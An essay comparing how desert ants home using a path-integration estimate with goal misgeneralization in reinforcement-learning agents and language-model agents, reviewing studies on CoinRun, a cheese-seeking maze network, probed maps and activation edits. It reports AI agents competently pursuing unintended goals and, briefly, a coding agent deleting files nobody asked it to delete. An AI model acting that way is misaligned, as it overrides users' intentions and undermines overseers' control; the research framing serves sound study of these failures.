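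Wehner and colleagues compare the representational approach with the epicycles of ancient astronomy, the small circles that Ptolemy added to the orbits of the planets. Epicycles could describe how the planets moved but hid the simpler arrangement behind the movement. They argue that talk of maps may likewise hide the specific solutions that evolved for particular problems. Yet they call the ant's template of the sky an internal representation. A home vector also requires far less than a map, since it relates only the ant and its nest. One can therefore reject the map and still hold that the vector is a representation.

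In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Bennett makes the preference for simple routines more exact with a test for when to explain an animal's behaviour by what it thinks and wants. Suppose one simple mechanism ties the movement of a chameleon's tongue to the position of the fly it catches. Bennett would then not say that the chameleon wants the fly and thinks this is how to get it, because the mechanism already explains everything that those thoughts and wants would explain. He accepts such explanations only if they unite behaviour that no single mechanism covers, as when an animal gets food in many different ways after many kinds of sensory evidence.

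The displaced ant's run does not pass this test easily, since an accumulator and a steering rule account for most of it. Homing as a whole does better, because polarized light, strides, moving ground, views, nest marks and carbon dioxide reach the ant through different senses but can all help it find the nest. Bennett counts varied evidence in an animal's favour even when the response is always the same kind of movement. But ants use these cues through a fairly small set of routines, some of which interfere with each other, as when a vector makes an ant run past its nest. Bennett treats this as a matter of degree, and by his standard the ant is probably somewhere in the middle.

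However, his test concerns thoughts and wants, and an accumulator could hold an estimate without being part of a mind that has either. Finding that a mechanism is simple does not show that it represents nothing. Strides and the apparent motion of the ground are different kinds of input, combined because both carry information about how far the ant has gone. A description of the accumulator that left out distance would not explain how these inputs are related.

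### From an inner state to a target

Some of the dispute comes from treating three claims as one. The weakest claim is that an internal state steers the ant. Ants caught halfway home ran on before searching, while equally trained ants caught at the nest entrance did not, so the cause of the difference must have been inside the ants. That cause need not be a representation. How far a wind-up toy travels also depends on how tightly its spring is wound, but nobody would say that the spring represents the distance to the wall, correctly or incorrectly.

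A stronger claim is that the ant's internal state contains an estimate of its position, and that this estimate can be wrong. The state depends on the ant's own travel, and experimenters have made it wrong in predictable ways, for example by fitting ants with stilts. The toy is no longer a good comparison here, because the tension of its spring depends on how far somebody has turned the key, not on where the toy is.

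The best evidence of this kind is probably that ants that had followed the pillars home twice ran away from the nest, in the direction that would have been right if they had overshot it. The arithmetic of the accumulator can explain this run, but not why an animal should have such a sum in it or why the result usually leads to a nest. Explaining those facts requires the relation between the sum and the nest's position, and a critic who accepts that relation as part of the explanation has little reason to object to calling the sum an estimate.

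The strongest claim is that the ant represents its target as a target. An estimate and a target can both be stored vectors, so the difference must be in how the ant uses them. The ant should revise an estimate that does not match the world, but should move if its present position does not match a target. Okasha describes one way this could work, in which a system compares an inner state that represents the goal with its actual state, and then alters the actual state.

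Wehner's 2008 model of homing has this form, with a stored reference of zero, but the damped-pendulum model does not. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama show how goals might exist without a stored target. They treat a goal as a temporary attractor, a state towards which an organism's coordinated sensing and moving tends to settle. The place where the vector is zero is such an attractor in the pendulum model, so on their account it would be the ant's goal even though the ant has no separate representation of it.

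Displacing ants from a feeder cannot show which of these models is correct. Trips to known feeders provide better evidence of a stored target. For the nest, the main evidence is that ants displaced all day shifted their homeward course slightly, but a learned correction could also explain that shift.

Rosenblueth and colleagues remarked in 1943 that an experimenter who stimulates the motor area of the brain sets off movements but not a purpose. They argued that a person who chooses to drink selects the purpose, and the right movements follow. Stimulating FC2 cells in flies comes closer to setting off a purpose, because the flies turned to a new heading instead of making one fixed movement. But that heading was only a direction, while a displaced ant is looking for a place.

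### If the nest were no longer worth reaching

Psychologists who study animal learning often mean something stricter by goal-directed action. Okasha describes two tests that Anthony Dickinson set out in 2001. The first is whether the action depends on the outcome still being a goal for the animal. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food and keeps pressing after an experimenter makes the food unattractive to it, its action is a habit. The second is whether the animal responds to the causal connection between action and outcome. If the food begins to depend on a different action, the animal must be able to learn this.

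A displaced ant's run to a fictive nest does not provide the first test, because displacement changes where the nest is relative to the ant, not its value to the ant. Forcing ants into their nest comes slightly closer to such a test, because once inside they stopped acting as if home were their goal. But entering the nest also reset their accumulators, so the change in behaviour cannot be attributed specifically to a change in the nest's value.

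Food would be easier to work with than the nest. An experimenter could train ants to visit two feeders with different foods, then make one food unattractive while the ants were in captivity. If the ants set out for the other feeder on their first trip afterward, they would have to remember what they had found at each feeder and take its changed value into account. The food would have to become unattractive away from the feeder, because an ant that had made a disappointing trip could have learned to avoid that course. Ants do search differently after finding 800 crumbs than after finding one, but they learned that difference at the feeder.

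Displacing ants on every trip comes close to the second test. Following the vector no longer led straight to the nest, and the ants adjusted their searches but barely changed their course. They responded to the change but never switched to an action that would have worked.

The run is still not a habit like the rat's, because a rat with a habit repeats a response it has practised, while an ant that finds food in a new place can run a vector it has never run before. The distinction between habits and goal-directed actions comes from work on animals pressing levers, and path integration fits neither category well. Okasha also considers the second test too strict, because an animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without understanding cause and effect. He prefers to ask whether behaviour is so flexible, complex and intelligent-seeming that no other explanation is feasible. The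 displaced ant's run does not meet that standard, since several models explain it without beliefs or desires.

### Whether talk of goals states facts

All these tests assume that there is a fact about what an animal's goal is. Okasha is not sure that biologists and philosophers are entitled to assume this. General biology seldom uses the term "goal-directed". People have applied it to processes that include a tadpole's growth into a frog, the control of body temperature and bird migration, and understanding one of these does not help to explain the others. Psychologists have also found that people tend from an early age to see purpose where there is none. Perhaps the processes have nothing in common except that they remind observers of somebody pursuing an aim.

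It is natural to watch a displaced ant circling on bare salt and think that it is looking for home. Okasha warns against this kind of reaction with the example of *Portia*, a spider that hunts other spiders and makes long detours during which it loses sight of its prey. The spider chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about the horizontal lines it can see. It seems to study the ground and plan a route, but anyone who credited it with a plan would understand it less well.

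Okasha thinks talk of goals could state objective facts, rather than projections, if goal-directed processes shared something inside the systems that produce them. He considers an inner representation of the goal the most promising candidate. By this standard, the case for a goal is stronger when an ant is heading to a known feeder than when it is heading home, because only the trip to food clearly requires a stored target. Observers may nonetheless have found the trip home more convincing because they could see the displaced ant searching for its nest where there was none.

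For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, as Okasha presents him, the only question is whether it helps to treat an animal as if it had beliefs and desires, so he would not look for such a dividing line. With the displaced ant, it helps up to a point. If we suppose that the ant wants to get home and believes its nest is at the end of the vector, we will correctly predict the run, the stop and the start of the search, but perhaps not that the ant keeps returning to the same spot after an hour without success.

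## A maze-solving network that goes where the cheese used to be

In reinforcement learning, trainers score what an AI agent achieves, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's network to raise its score. If two aims earn the same score throughout training, the agent can end up with either, and its trainers may notice the difference only when its surroundings change.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, distinguish two ways an agent can misgeneralize. In capability misgeneralization, it acts incompetently. In goal misgeneralization, it competently pursues a different goal from the one its trainers intended. To show why the distinction matters, they describe an agent that plans with two learned models, one predicting the outcome of each action and the other predicting how much reward each situation will bring. Improving the first model should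 make the agent more competent, but if the second model is biased, the agent also gets better at pursuing the wrong goal.

They also define an agent as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to certain favoured outcomes. One of their examples is PlaNet, an agent that generates many possible action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and uses the predicted rewards to choose among them. PlaNet meets the definition if its reward model represents outcomes in the world.

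No experiment has shown that the displaced ant does this. A home vector can steer an ant without the ant predicting what will happen if it runs that way. In one model of the search, the ant does choose each step by its chance of finding the nest, but much simpler rules produce similar loops.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

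Another agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was moved to random places, the agent still went to the corner. A third agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

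To distinguish these failures from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path, τ (tau). The agent may have been pursuing some reward *R*, or it may have been following some fixed rule *d* without pursuing anything. The probabilities of the path under the two explanations are

p(agent) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p(device) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

where η (eta) is the probability given to each reward or rule beforehand, and the sums run over all the rewards or rules considered. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new setting but the first probability is on average the higher. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of over 99.9 per cent that a path to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent. For an agent that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability was about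 7 per cent.

By this definition, the displaced ant would also be a case of goal misgeneralization, because it fails to reach its nest and its path fits the aim of reaching the fictive nest very well. But carrying the ant changed only the accuracy of its estimate of where it is. With a definition that relies on paths and rewards, we cannot distinguish an agent that has a new goal from one that is mistaken about its position.

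The coin experiment has the same ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent might not recognize the coin in a new position. If so, the agent could still be aiming for coins.

The experimenters also looked at the agent's internal evaluations. Their training method uses a critic, which predicts future reward, and an actor, which chooses the moves. The critic's predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the experimenters made the end wall permeable, the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the actor continued through it all 114 times it got there. Inferring the agent's goal from the critic alone would therefore have given the wrong stopping place.

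### Cheese or corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of one of these networks. In its training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares. At every step, the network receives a picture of the whole maze, including the cheese, and it has no memory (as noted in an earlier online post about the same work, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*). So unlike an ant, it cannot carry forward an old error about its position.

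The researchers ran the network in thousands of mazes where the cheese lay outside the training region and the path to it branched off from the path to the corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes. In the others, it often went to the corner and sometimes went to neither.

Someone who always guessed that the network would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. A statistical model using three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time, which removes more than a third of the errors. The network was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner, many steps from the fork, or far from the fork in a straight line. The distance between cheese and corner mattered most. Leaving it out lowered the model's accuracy to 75.9 per cent, while leaving out either of the other two lowered it by less than one percentage point.

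The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because only the number of steps should matter to an efficient agent in a maze. Mini and colleagues suggest that cheese that looks close activates the pursuit of cheese. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. One could equally describe the network as having a single, more complicated preference for cheese near both the fork and the corner. The statistics show that the choice is not random, but they do not show how many goals produce it.

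### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of values that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and found eleven channels with high values at the position of the cheese. When they moved the cheese, the high values moved too.

Researchers tested what eleven of the network's channels do by running the network in one maze while replacing those channels' activity with activity recorded in another. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely move at the fork in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40 per cent when it was not. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's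 position, but also some other information.

The result was weaker when averaged over every free square in 30 mazes. Replacing the channels' activity with activity from random mazes changed the probabilities of the network's moves by 1.26 per cent, compared with 0.88 per cent when the activity came from mazes with the cheese in the same place. Making the same replacements in eleven channels picked at random gave changes of 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. Such averages may hide large changes at a few important squares, but Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast is smaller than it should be if their hypothesis were entirely accurate.

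The researchers then made an activation edit, a change to the network's activity while it runs. They set one value in a cheese-tracking channel to a large positive number and left the other 32,767 values at that stage of the network unchanged. The network often went to the part of the maze corresponding to the edited value, much as flies took a new course when a laser activated their goal cells.

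To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and aimed the edit at each square in turn. They then calculated

P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the *n* correct moves on the shortest path to that square. *P* is a kind of average probability per move. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven.

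If the network had a 0.647 probability of choosing correctly at every move, it would complete a ten-move path without a wrong turn only 1.3 per cent of the time. With a probability of 0.695, it would do so 2.6 per cent of the time. It can recover from wrong turns, so it may still reach the target more often than that. Edits worked less well for squares far from the usual route to the corner, and real cheese on a square attracted the network more strongly than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

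### Did the edit change the goal?

Mini and colleagues call the eleven channels goal representations. But an edit that puts a high value where there is no cheese may only make the network act as if cheese were there. If so, the edit changes the network's estimate of where the cheese is but not its tendency to go to cheese. The earlier post's description of the channels as passing on messages about the cheese's location fits this reading.

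A second kind of edit also suggests this. The researchers recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the network's activity as it moved through the maze made it much less likely to go to the cheese. In many mazes, it moved just as it did when there was no cheese. The same vector worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If the subtraction had weakened a general attraction to cheese, the position should not have mattered. The result fits better with the subtraction hiding cheese at one spot, though in a few mazes the network behaved differently from how it did without cheese.

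The researchers made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a version that had an open path to its extreme top right. Adding this vector made the network more likely to go to the corner. They suggest that it raises the priority of going there, which would be a change of goal. However, subtracting the vector did not make the network less likely to go to the corner, which is hard to explain if the vector simply sets a priority.

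A follow-up study, a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town summarized in *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, tried to change which of several objects an agent goes for. The agent had learned to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before reaching a gem. In a test maze without locks, it could have gone straight to the gem, but 93 per cent of the time it still took the blue key first. When the researcher added 4.8 to every value in one layer of the network, it took the green key first 94 per cent of the time.

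The edit may have changed the agent's target, or it may have produced another false estimate, this time of how far the task has progressed. It looks like a change of target because the keys had not moved and one number added everywhere cannot single out a new place. But the values in that layer also rise naturally during a game and jump each time the agent collects something, so the summary suggests that raising them imitates a later stage, when the blue key is already gone. On that explanation, the agent goes for the green key because its internal activity wrongly indicates that it has finished with the blue one.

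The study used one game and a small network, and the edits pushed the network into states it does not normally reach. In the network's first layer, some channels detected only one kind of object, such as the blue key or the gem. In later layers, the same channels responded to all the objects, with different strengths, so a search there for one channel per goal would have failed.

### A network that makes plans

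None of these experiments shows an agent choosing its moves by predicting their outcomes, as Ngo and colleagues' definition requires. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing this. Its agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle where it has to push four boxes onto four marked squares and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

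The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, the probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Other probes did the same for the agent's own steps. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to marked squares. In some examples, the agent's activity first showed a short route that would not work and then a longer one that would. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move.

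The team then used activation edits to make the agent take a long route where it would normally take a short one. In the last of the network's three layers, the edits succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time for the agent's own path and 80.6 per cent for the path of a box. Edits of similar size based on untrained probes succeeded 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of the time, respectively.

This is good evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. It is weaker evidence about the agent's goal, because the experimenters changed the agent's route but not its destination, and counted an edit as successful only if the agent still solved the puzzle.

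### Wrong estimate or different goal

The displaced ant and the maze network can both end up at an empty place, but for different reasons. The ant is heading for its nest with a false estimate of its own position. If an experimenter could correct its accumulator by the distance and direction of the displacement, the ant should run to the real nest. The network may go to the corner even though it receives an accurate picture of the maze with the cheese in it and the eleven channels register where the cheese is, so a sharper picture would not help.

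This suggests testing an agent that goes to the wrong place by correcting its information and seeing whether it still goes there. An agent with a wrong estimate should change course, while an agent with a different goal should keep going there, perhaps more efficiently than before.

The distinction is less clear inside a network. The signal from distant cheese might be too weak when it reaches the layers that determine the move, which would also explain why straight-line distance matters. One could then say that part of the network has a poor estimate of where the cheese is, while an earlier part has a good one. But the trainers would still have to change the network itself, since its input already contains all the necessary information.

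The most direct remedy is to train the agent in situations where the two aims require different behavior. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. The maze agent was harder to correct. It went to the cheese more reliably as the region where the cheese could appear during training grew, but it kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

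This remedy depends on somebody noticing which two aims the training has failed to separate. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explores a more general approach, using a similar maze with the cheese usually in one corner. Regret is the gap between the best score an agent could have achieved and the score it did achieve, and minimax regret training tries to make the largest regret as small as possible. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else, so the training should favour those mazes, even if they are rare and nobody has identified the corner as the problem.

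Further training does not necessarily remove an earlier goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to go to objects of a particular colour and shape, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then gave the agents pairs of objects to choose between, including colours and shapes that had never appeared in training. For each agent, they gave every object a score and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

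1 / (1 + e^(−(score A − score B)))

Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted which object the agent would reach more often, and were correct for 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore largely consistent, although their training had not required this. The agents also remained somewhat attracted to the first object's features after the second stage, even when those features were no longer related to the reward. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second object's new feature much less.

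It is hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to pursue. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally mattered more than colour. But an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time.

### Finding the way without sight

Some artificial agents navigate more like the ant. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents without vision or touch to reach a point in simulated houses, given only the point's coordinates and information about their own movement. In unfamiliar houses, the agents reached the goal 95.1 per cent of the time, often by following walls, while agents without memory almost never reached it.

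To find out what the memory contained, the researchers let one agent walk from a starting point to a goal, then copied its final memory into a second agent at the same starting point. The second agent took a much more direct route than the first. On a scale where 100 per cent means always succeeding by the shortest path, the first agents scored 62.9 per cent and the second ones 85.0 per cent. But the second agents had also had training of their own, so it is fairer to compare them with agents that had the same training but received an empty memory, which scored about 13 points lower. The researchers also moved an untrained network along the same path, and its memories helped no more than empty ones. A copied memory helped just as much on the way back from the goal to the start, so it held more than a list of moves to repeat.

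These agents have an easier task than the ant in one respect, because they do not have to do path integration. The simulator adds up their movements without error and gives them their current position at every step. They also receive a signal when they are within half a metre of the goal, because without it they did not learn to stop reliably. Their memory seems to store where they can and cannot walk.

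The estimate, the target and part of the stopping rule are therefore separate inputs, and an experimenter could change them one at a time. If someone moved such an agent 5 m east without updating its position reading, it should try to stop 5 m east of the real goal, like an ant at a fictive nest. Correcting the reading should be enough to send the agent to the real goal.

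## Whether a language-model agent's errors lie in its goal or its map

A language model is a network trained to continue text. It becomes an agent when a program repeatedly gives it a description of a situation and carries out the action the model outputs. People can give such an agent its goal in words, which they can't do with an ant. If the agent then goes the wrong way, its estimate of its surroundings may be false, or something other than the stated goal may be guiding its actions.

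Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to determine whether an agent's errors came from its goal or its map. They decoded a map of the surroundings from a model's internal activity, then checked whether the model's wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate.

### Reading a map from the model

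The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. At every step it received the whole grid as text, with one symbol for each square. It reasoned briefly in writing, then chose to move up, down, left or right. The grids measured 7 to 15 squares on a side and ranged from open floors to mazes. A move counted as correct if it lay on a shortest path to the goal square.

The model made more mistakes as the grids got larger and more crowded with walls. All its moves were right on open floors, but only 66.6 per cent were right in mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference.

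The researchers chose fully visible grids because models did badly when part of the grid was hidden. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, backtracked needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. In the visible grids, the model had all the information it needed at every step, so its errors, unlike a displaced ant's, could not come from missing information.

The researchers trained probes on the model's activity just before it began to reason. A probe received this activity and the coordinates of one square, and predicted what was there. Repeating this for every square produced a map. A non-linear probe identified about 70 to 76 per cent of squares correctly, depending on the size of the grid. In grids of 11 by 11 squares it reached 75.7 per cent, while a linear probe, which can only add up weighted values, reached 39.1 per cent. The activity therefore contains information about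 the grid, but the non-linear probe has to transform the activity to extract it, and the model may not use the information in that form.

The maps were blurred. The probe often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, though its best estimates of the agent's and the goal's positions were less than two steps off on average.

### Wrong in the grid, right by the map

A small invented grid shows how a blurred map could cause a mistake. A is the agent, G the goal and # a wall.

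```
  0 1 2 3 4
0 # # # # #
1 # _ G _ #
2 # _ _ _ #
3 # _ A _ #
4 # # # # #
```

The goal is two steps straight up, so "up" is the only right move. Suppose the decoded map puts the goal one square too far left, in row 1, column 1. By that map the goal is three steps away, and both "up" and "left" bring the agent closer. If the agent moves left, it is now three steps from the real goal instead of two, but the move is right by the map. The map could not explain a move down, which would take the agent farther from both the real goal and the decoded one.

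Across all grid sizes, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were correct according to the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the true grid, an average of 57.9 per cent were correct according to the map, ranging from 37.4 per cent in mazes to 88.4 per cent in grids with few walls. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate or fuzzy maps, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, can explain a substantial fraction of the failures.

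But if the model were acting on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better than they fit the true grid. Instead, 86.9 per cent of moves were correct in the true grid, slightly more than were correct on the map. The next table gives percentages of all moves, with approximate values in the last two columns derived from the published figures.

| Grid size | Right in the true grid | Right by the map | Wrong in the grid, right by the map | Right in the grid, wrong by the map |
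|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 1 | 9 |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 2 | 9 |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 12 | 19 |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 13 | 14 |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 13 | 13 |

The map fails to explain at least as many correct moves as it explains mistakes. A map with random errors would also make some wrong moves look correct by chance, and the paper gives no baseline for how many.

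Arghal and colleagues suggest that the map does worse than the true grid because they reduced each blur to its most likely square. When they allowed several candidate squares for the agent and the goal, the maps fitted the moves better than the true grid did. But that comparison is too generous to the maps if a move has to suit only one of the candidates. In the small grid, if the goal might be in any of the three squares of the top row, "left", "up" and "right" all count as correct. So the 57.9 per cent is better taken as the share of mistakes that a false map could explain than as the share it caused.

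### Changing the map

The displacement and stilts experiments provide stronger evidence because the experimenters themselves made the ant's estimate false. Arghal and colleagues tried something similar with a model. They recorded its activity in a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place, then copied that activity into a run on the original grid.

When the researchers copied the activity of a single layer, the model's move did not change in any of 456 runs. Copying all the layers at once did change it. But replacing everything the model has computed from the grid's symbols is close to showing it another grid, so this result does not identify an internal map that steers the moves. The single-layer copies may have had no effect because the information is spread over many layers, as they suggest, or because the model does not use the information the probe reads.

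The closest parallel to altering an ant's estimate comes from other tasks. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) had language models reason about how entities were related. When they disturbed a small set of the models' internal links between those entities, they implanted "false memories", and the models' behaviour changed in predictable ways.

### A good map and a bad move

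*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on GPT-OSS-20B by an overlapping team, points out that an agent can also err by failing to turn an accurate map and a suitable goal into the right move. The team analysed 3,194 decisions in a 9-by-9 grid with a key and a locked door.

To measure this failure, they estimated from the model's own choices a value *g* for each state it could move into. They then calculated

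R = max over a of E[g(a)] − E[g(chosen move)]

where *g(a)* is the value of the state that move *a* leads to. E is the average over all the states the agent might be in, weighted by the probabilities that the probes give them. R is zero when the agent makes the best move by its decoded map, and grows as it passes up better ones.

R fell from 0.467 to 0.268 after the model reasoned, even though the decoded map became vaguer. Reasoning therefore seems to have improved the moves without sharpening the map. The values are a weak part of this measure. In states kept back for testing, they predicted only 29.2 per cent of the model's choices before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it, whereas guessing among four moves would give 25 per cent.

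Three cases are easier to interpret. In each, the model walked into a wall although, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. The question may have brought out information that the model had not used when it chose its move, but it is still hard to blame these mistakes on an inability to see the wall, and walking into it served no obvious goal.

The model's written reasoning strongly affected its moves. The researchers interrupted the reasoning and added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. When the model had given its first choice a probability below 70 per cent, it always switched to the suggested move. Even at 95 per cent or more, it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases. By contrast, pushing its internal activity in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than a random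 push. A mistaken sentence in the reasoning could therefore make the agent choose the wrong move without any change in its map or its goal.

Larger models have similar trouble. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested models of up to 70 billion parameters in games with hidden information, including simplified poker. Probes usually recovered the hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, more accurately than the models stated them. In about 95 per cent of games, the models would have earned more by acting optimally on what the probes found.

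### Replacing the goal

Researchers have changed the goal of a larger model by altering its internal activity. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a coding model with 32 billion parameters a list of two to four small tasks to program in order, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the current position, whose output indicated the next task. The next task was usually readable several words or symbols before the model began to write it. When they copied the heads' output into the model's processing of a program in another language, the model started the same task there, in different code.

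The researchers then made two edits, using a broader set of 250 heads. The first replaced what the heads read from the task list with what they would have read from another list. The model then wrote the next task on that other list about 94 per cent of the time. The second edit left the list alone and replaced the signal the heads use to search it, which seems to carry a record of what is already finished. In about 57 per cent of cases, the model skipped a task it had not yet done, as if it were complete. The same edit to randomly chosen heads had this effect only about 3 per cent of the time.

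The first edit changes the target, and the second changes the estimate of how far the work has progressed. The first edit is close to rewriting the instructions, since it changes how the model interprets them.

A captive ant can keep its home vector for days, but the coding model has no loop that could carry a state forward indefinitely from word to word. Sen Sharma and colleagues find evidence that it repeatedly retrieves the goal from the instructions. They note that this would not count as having a goal if a goal must be one continuously maintained state, though it would on accounts that let an agent retrieve its goal when needed.

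### Overlooking the evidence

An agent can also go wrong by not updating its estimate. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied agents doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. In a typical failure, an agent that needs a knife reads that one is on the table in front of it but goes elsewhere to look for one.

The researchers collected 100 such cases and tested the agents' beliefs with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a key was in a box. They scored each belief as

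A = y · [(ℓ(yes) − ℓ(no)) − b]

Here ℓ is the score the model gives to each answer, and *b* is the difference between the two scores when the model sees the question without any history. It corrects for a general leaning towards one answer. *y* is 1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no, so a positive *A* means the belief is correct. More than 90 per cent of the answers matched what the agents wrote in their next piece of reasoning.

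Before the agents acted, *A* was close to zero. After they acted, but before they saw the result, they formed a strong false belief about it. Reading the result weakened this belief only slightly. Wang and colleagues call this persistence "belief inertia". When the agents saw only the two most recent turns, 95 per cent of the cases remained, so a long history does not explain it.

When the researchers added a description of the true state, the agents held correct beliefs and completed more of the tasks. The description may have told them more than the one fact they had overlooked, so correcting that belief may not account for all of the improvement. But the task had not changed, and better information alone improved the agents' results, which suggests that their errors lay in the map.

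A *C. fortis* ant searching on bare ground has no such report to overlook. The ants whose home vector stayed wrong after experimenters returned them to a familiar feeder are a closer parallel.

To reduce belief inertia, Wang and colleagues had agents predict the result of an action, compare the prediction with what happened, and write down a revised belief. Small models trained in this method improved by about 10 percentage points on average. The much larger DeepSeek V3.2, which received only instructions, gained about 3 points.

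### Judging an agent by its results

An agent that fails a task may still have the right goal. The agent looking for a second knife is trying to do what it was told, so training it to be more obedient would not help it notice the first knife.

Success can be just as misleading. Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on grids where it had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. The successful runs could not have revealed this attraction, because in those runs the model needed the key to reach the goal.

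Even when an agent's goal is known, its behaviour may not reveal its map. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove limits on what an observer can infer. They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how each works in its usual patients. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The researchers build two models of the disease that the AI might have learned, and calculate from each how often each treatment should succeed in the new patients.

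| What the AI has learned | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% |
| Second model | 80% | 40% |

Both models make the same predictions for the usual patients, so watching the AI treat them would never show which model it has learned. But with the new patients, it would choose treatment 1 if it had learned the first model and treatment 0 if it had learned the second.

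Some errors may serve no goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure how much of a model's error comes from variation between repeated attempts at the same task rather than from a consistent bias. A false map or a different goal should produce mainly consistent errors, as when Collett and colleagues' displaced ants all ran in nearly the same wrong direction. Larger models erred more consistently in some experiments but not in others, so size alone seems unlikely to remove the variation between attempts.

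Incidents outside the laboratory are harder to classify. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may be pursuing an aim of its own, or it may have misunderstood or lost track of its instructions. The study's classifier treats ambiguous cases as ordinary errors. That assumption will become less plausible for some incidents as models become more capable.

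Correcting an agent's information is still a useful test, but Okcu and colleagues' results make it less decisive. An agent that continues to fail with the right information may have a different goal, or it may be bad at acting on what it knows. To tell these apart, an evaluator can change the situation and check whether the errors keep leading to the same thing. The maze network's errors often led to the corner and GPT-OSS-20B's often led towards the key, but an error such as walking into a wall doesn't bring an agent closer to anything.

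### Whether goals can be measured

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any such test measures an objective property of the agent. They criticise a method that scores behaviour by how well it serves a supposed goal. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none. No route is better than any other, so the method cannot distinguish a mouse searching for cheese from one wandering at random.

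The displaced ant suggests an answer to this objection. It searches where there is no nest, but an observer can recognise the search by measuring the ant's movements from its estimate of the nest's position. Scoring a model's moves against its decoded map applies the same idea, but depends on the model using that map. For the ant, experimenters can instead calculate the estimate from a journey they have watched.

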